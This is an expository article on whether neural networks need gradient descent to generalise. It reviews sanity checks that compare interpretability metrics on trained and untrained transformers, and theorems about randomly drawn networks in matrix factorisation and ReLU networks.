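Their experiment supports the first half of this argument better than the second. It varied only the size of the initial weights, and these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer it follows. In such layers, the size of the weights barely affects which function the untrained network computes, and mainly affects how large a training step of a given length is relative to the weights. The 26-point spread therefore shows that the recipe matters, but not that the networks began biased towards different functions and then kept or lost those biases. We would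 also expect similar results from every starting point if the architecture strongly favoured one kind of solution. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one property of the initial weights and only ResNets on CIFAR-10.

### Untrained transformers as a control

Guess and Check is infeasible for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of guessing even three tokens correctly is 1 in 125 trillion. Interpretability researchers use untrained networks instead, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps.

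Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight table replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
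- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) and the output table.

To score each dictionary entry, Heap and colleagues had a language model read examples of text that activated the entry and write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the activating tokens in other text were marked correctly. The average scores for trained and random transformers were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

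This last result suggests that an autoencoder can find a direction for "dog" in a random transformer because the word still enters with the same vector each time and the layers do not erase it. A language model can then easily describe an entry that activates on a single word. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve this structure in the text or amplify it.

A measure of how many different tokens activate an entry did separate the two. If a token $t$ accounts for a share $p_t$ of the entry's activation, the entropy is

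$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

An entry that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstraction directly, since an entry can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract.

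Other comparisons have separated trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores differed between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. So the failure to distinguish trained from random networks occurs only with particular combinations of measure, model and data. The result also depends on which random network is used. On several measures, the versions with randomised tables were more similar to the trained model than the untrained model was, perhaps because they kept the size of the trained weights.

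Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values, and in a second they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. A third version fixed the weights that determine when each entry activates. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used individual entries as probes for concepts. The second version is not very random, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. This experiment tests whether the autoencoder finds the network's real features, while the experiment by Heap and colleagues tests whether the score depends on the network having learned anything.

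If a measure scores an untrained network as highly as a trained one, the score is not evidence of learning, though the trained network may still have learned something. The score would probably also stay high under a different optimiser, since it is high without any training. A researcher who compared only Adam with SGD could report that the architecture produces interpretable features under either method, when the score reflected single words in the input. Including an untrained network in the comparison guards against this mistake.

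The outliers in the residual stream, which grew during training with Adam, seem to pass this check. The entropy of dictionary entries also passes, so it is a better candidate than the interpretability score for comparing optimisers.

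## What has been proved about randomly drawn networks

Peleg and Hein's experiments conflict with those of Pakman and colleagues on whether width helps randomly drawn networks. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including networks far too large for Guess and Check. It can also show what is true of most weight settings that fit the data, whereas experiments can only sample those settings. But theorists usually have to make assumptions that are untrue of real networks, so the assumptions need as much attention as the result.

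### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The theorems in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* concern matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements of it. Suppose we know three of the four entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & ?\end{pmatrix}$$

Any number could fill the last entry and still fit the measurements. But if the hidden matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, the missing number must be 4. A method generalises well here if it predicts the unmeasured part correctly, which requires a preference for low rank.

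The model represents the matrix as a product of $d$ weight matrices, where $d$ is the depth, sometimes with a non-linear function between them. The width $k$, the number of neurons in each layer between the input and the output, is large enough for the product to have any rank, so the architecture does not force the right answer. Guess and Check stops when the product matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

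### Why width hurts Guess and Check

In the simplest case, with two tables and no non-linear function, each entry of the product is a sum over the $k$ neurons:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} a_{il}\, b_{lj}$$

With a single neuron, the product would always have rank one, and the three known entries would determine the fourth. As the number of neurons grows, each entry becomes a sum of many small random terms and approaches a Gaussian, and the four entries become independent of one another. Guess and Check may discard many draws before it finds one with the three known entries near 1, 2 and 2, but the fourth entry is still as random as it was in the first draw.

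The width theorem applies to networks of any depth and to any set of measurements. As the width grows, the chance that Guess and Check gets the unmeasured part right approaches the chance that a single random draw, made without using the data, gets it right. With Gaussian weights, the gap between these two chances is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the width, so quadrupling the width halves this bound.

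The proof requires either an anti-symmetric non-linear function, such as tanh, for which $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, or no non-linear function at all. ReLU does not qualify because it turns negative numbers into zero. Its outputs are never negative, so entries in the same row of the product remain correlated at any width, and the known entries still provide information about the missing one. The theorem also fixes the tolerance before the width grows, so it does not rule out that Guess and Check would do well at every width if the tolerance were strict enough.

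An earlier theorem supplies the comparison with gradient descent. It covers two tables with no non-linear function and proves that gradient descent from very small random weights recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability. It assumes that the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property: for every matrix $W$ up to a certain rank,

$$(1-\delta)\,\|W\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \langle A_i, W\rangle^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|W\|^2$$

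where $\langle A_i, W\rangle$ is the $i$-th measurement, $\|W\|$ is the size of the matrix and $\delta$ is a constant below 1. Low-rank matrices that differ clearly must therefore give clearly different measurements. Reading off three entries fails this test, because a matrix with zeros in those places and a 1 in the fourth has rank one but gives only zeros. Measurements that mix all the entries with random coefficients usually pass if there are enough of them. Together, the two theorems give what the paper believes is the first proven case in which Guess and Check generalises worse than gradient descent.

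### Why depth helps it

Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio would be about 58 after ten layers and more than 3,300 after twenty. Random layers do not all stretch the same direction most, but the ratio still grows exponentially with depth, so the product approaches a rank-one matrix. Guess and Check then draws mostly matrices that nearly have the right rank, and only those close to the hidden matrix match the measurements.

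According to the depth theorem, the chance that Guess and Check fails to recover the hidden matrix is at most a constant divided by $d$. The assumptions are stricter than those of the width theorem. There is no non-linear function, the hidden matrix has rank one, the restricted isometry property holds for ranks up to two, and the Gaussian weights are rescaled so that the product always has size 1. Deep random products tend to be close to rank one, which helps because the hidden matrix also has rank one. The theorem does not cover hidden matrices of rank two, which a deep random product would rarely come close to. This dependence on the hidden matrix may partly explain why Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt random draws in image classifiers.

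The paper's experiments used 5-by-5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, and eight random seeds for each setting. As width increased, Guess and Check got worse until it did no better than a random draw that ignored the data. As depth increased to ten layers, its performance approached that of gradient descent, which did well throughout. The same pattern appeared with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero and which neither theorem covers. Gradient descent did somewhat less well there. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that Guess and Check took too long to find a fit.

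Neither theorem predicts what happens in a network that is both very wide and very deep, because the unspecified constant in the width theorem depends on the depth, and the one in the depth theorem depends on the width.

### Counting the copies of a small network

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a more favourable result for networks whose weights can take only $Q$ values. They assume some small network labels every input correctly. A larger network computes the same function if some of its neurons copy the small network and the others have no effect.

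Suppose the small network has 10 inputs, 2 hidden neurons and one output, and the large one has 100 hidden neurons and therefore 1,100 weights. To copy the small network, the large one needs the right values for the 20 weights leading into two of its hidden neurons and for all 100 weights leading to the output, 98 of which must be zero. The remaining 980 weights can take any value because they lead into neurons cut off from the output. A random draw therefore computes the small network's function with probability at least $Q^{-120}$, which is tiny but vastly larger than $Q^{-1100}$.

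If this probability is $p$, Guess and Check typically stops after at most about $1/p$ draws. In effect, it picks from a list of that many networks, drawn before anyone looked at the data. A shorter list is less likely to contain a bad network that fits by luck. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the error on new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples exceeds

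$$\frac{\log(1/p) + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With four possible values per weight, about 1,800 examples are enough to keep the error to 10 per cent with 95 per cent certainty. A standard bound based on all 1,100 weights gives about 15,300.

The architecture affects how strong this bias is. If two neighbouring layers have 100 neurons each, copying a small network with 10 neurons in each layer fixes about 1,010 of the large network's weights between those layers. If every neuron also has its own scale, as with batch normalisation, copying fixes only about 300, because setting a neuron's scale to zero switches it off.

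Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a training method can generalise badly only if it favours the small set of solutions that generalise badly. Such a method could still exist. Peleg and Hein's experiments show that SGD can favour a small subset of the networks that fit the data, although the subset it favoured in their experiments generalised unusually well.

### From counting to volume

If weights can take any value in a range, the chance of drawing a particular value exactly is zero, so the count above no longer works. Buzaglo and colleagues handled this case only for networks with two layers. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth, with every weight drawn uniformly between $-M$ and $M$. They build large networks around a small one according to three rules:

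- The neurons that copy the small network have weights close to the original ones.
- The extra neurons receive almost nothing from the copied part and have strongly negative biases, so ReLU sets their output to zero.
- The weights that carry the extra neurons' output onwards can have any value, because they multiply zero.

If the large network is deeper, its additional layers pass the small network's values on nearly unchanged. For example, a network 50 neurons wide and 6 layers deep can contain one that is 5 wide and 3 deep. With three inputs and one output, the large network has 13,000 weights, counting biases. It computes nearly the same function as the small network as long as 1,705 of those weights stay within narrow ranges, and the other 11,295 can take any value. One small network therefore corresponds to a region of the large network's weight space.

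Madhow and Wang compare the volume of this region with the volume of networks that fit the data but generalise badly. A network that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs gets 100 random examples all right with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. More examples rule out more of the bad networks, but none of those built around the small network. So with enough data, networks that generalise well make up almost all the volume of networks that fit.

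The resulting error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where $w$ and $d$ are the width and depth of the small network, $W$ and $D$ are those of the large one, and $n$ is the number of examples. The error here is the share of new inputs for which the output misses the right value by more than a chosen tolerance. The example gives $5 \times 3 \times 50 \times 6 = 4{,}500$ for the numerator, well below the 13,000 weights. The depth $d$ appears because small deviations in the copied weights can grow from layer to layer, which forces narrower ranges. For small networks that are unusually stable, Madhow and Wang prove a better rate.

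The constants and logarithms left out of this formula have a large effect. If inputs and weights lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the full bound multiplies the 1,705 restricted weights by a logarithmic factor of about 62. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent certainty then takes about 1.06 million examples, about 80 times the number of weights. The guarantee requires fewer examples than weights only if the large network is more than about 4,200 neurons wide. Random networks may need far fewer examples, because the bound gives only a sufficient number.

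### Fitting wrong labels

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change $m$ of the $n$ labels by a limited amount, and require the network to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. The error, measured against the true function, is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}$$

In the example, $wD$ is 30, so 30 wrong labels double the numerator to 9,000. The proof adds to the small network a part that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, with about $m/D$ spikes per layer. The large network must be wide enough to hold this part, and $M$ must be large enough to make the spikes steep. The inputs must also be far enough apart that a spike at one example doesn't affect its neighbours.

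The result is most useful when wrong labels are rare. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound settles at about $W$ times that share, even before counting constants and logarithmic factors. With a width of 50 and 2 per cent of labels wrong, that product is already 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Whether the theorems conflict

One set of theorems includes a case where wide random networks learn nothing about the unmeasured part of their target, while the other guarantees that random networks generalise. The two are compatible because Madhow and Wang's guarantee weakens as width grows. In the example with 1.06 million data points, the upper limit on the error is 10 per cent at a width of 50 but reaches 100 per cent at about 500. The theorem therefore allows wider random networks to perform no better than chance.

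The width theorem for matrix factorisation concerns just this situation, in which the width grows and the data stay the same. More data could not keep up anyway, since 25 independent measurements determine a 5-by-5 matrix completely. The settings differ in other ways too:

| | Matrix factorisation, width theorem | Deep lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear function | None, or an anti-symmetric one | ReLU |
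| Random weights | Get smaller as the network gets wider | Range stays the same |
| Biases | None | Used to switch off extra neurons |
| Test | Parts of the matrix that no measurement touched | New inputs of the same kind as the training examples |

In both settings, a wide network has more surplus neurons whose effects must cancel or vanish before it behaves like a small one. But Madhow and Wang's bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that width does harm and cannot settle Peleg and Hein's disagreement with Pakman and colleagues. The bound also weakens with depth, whereas depth helps in matrix factorisation. Both can be true because the actual error can fall while an upper limit on it rises.

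### Transformers, real data and internal structure

None of these theorems covers transformers. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that their argument would extend to attention layers with redundant heads, but only without LayerNorm, and they do not prove it.

We also don't know whether real data meet the assumptions. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that for ResNet-50, which has an error of about 25 per cent on ImageNet, their bound would require a network with a twentieth of the channels per layer, or about 159,000 parameters, to label the images correctly. They cannot check whether such a network exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it even if it does.

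The theorems concern only a network's outputs, which is the more basic limitation for interpretability. Madhow and Wang use copies of a small network to show that good solutions take up enough volume, but a typical random solution need not contain such a copy. A researcher who looked inside a typical solution might find no trace of the small network, even if both networks gave the same output on nearly every input.

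Buzaglo and colleagues asked whether random solutions tend to have sparse representations, in which few components are active. They tested this in a simple linear model where only one input mattered. Two or three layers made little difference, but random solutions became sparser in deeper models.
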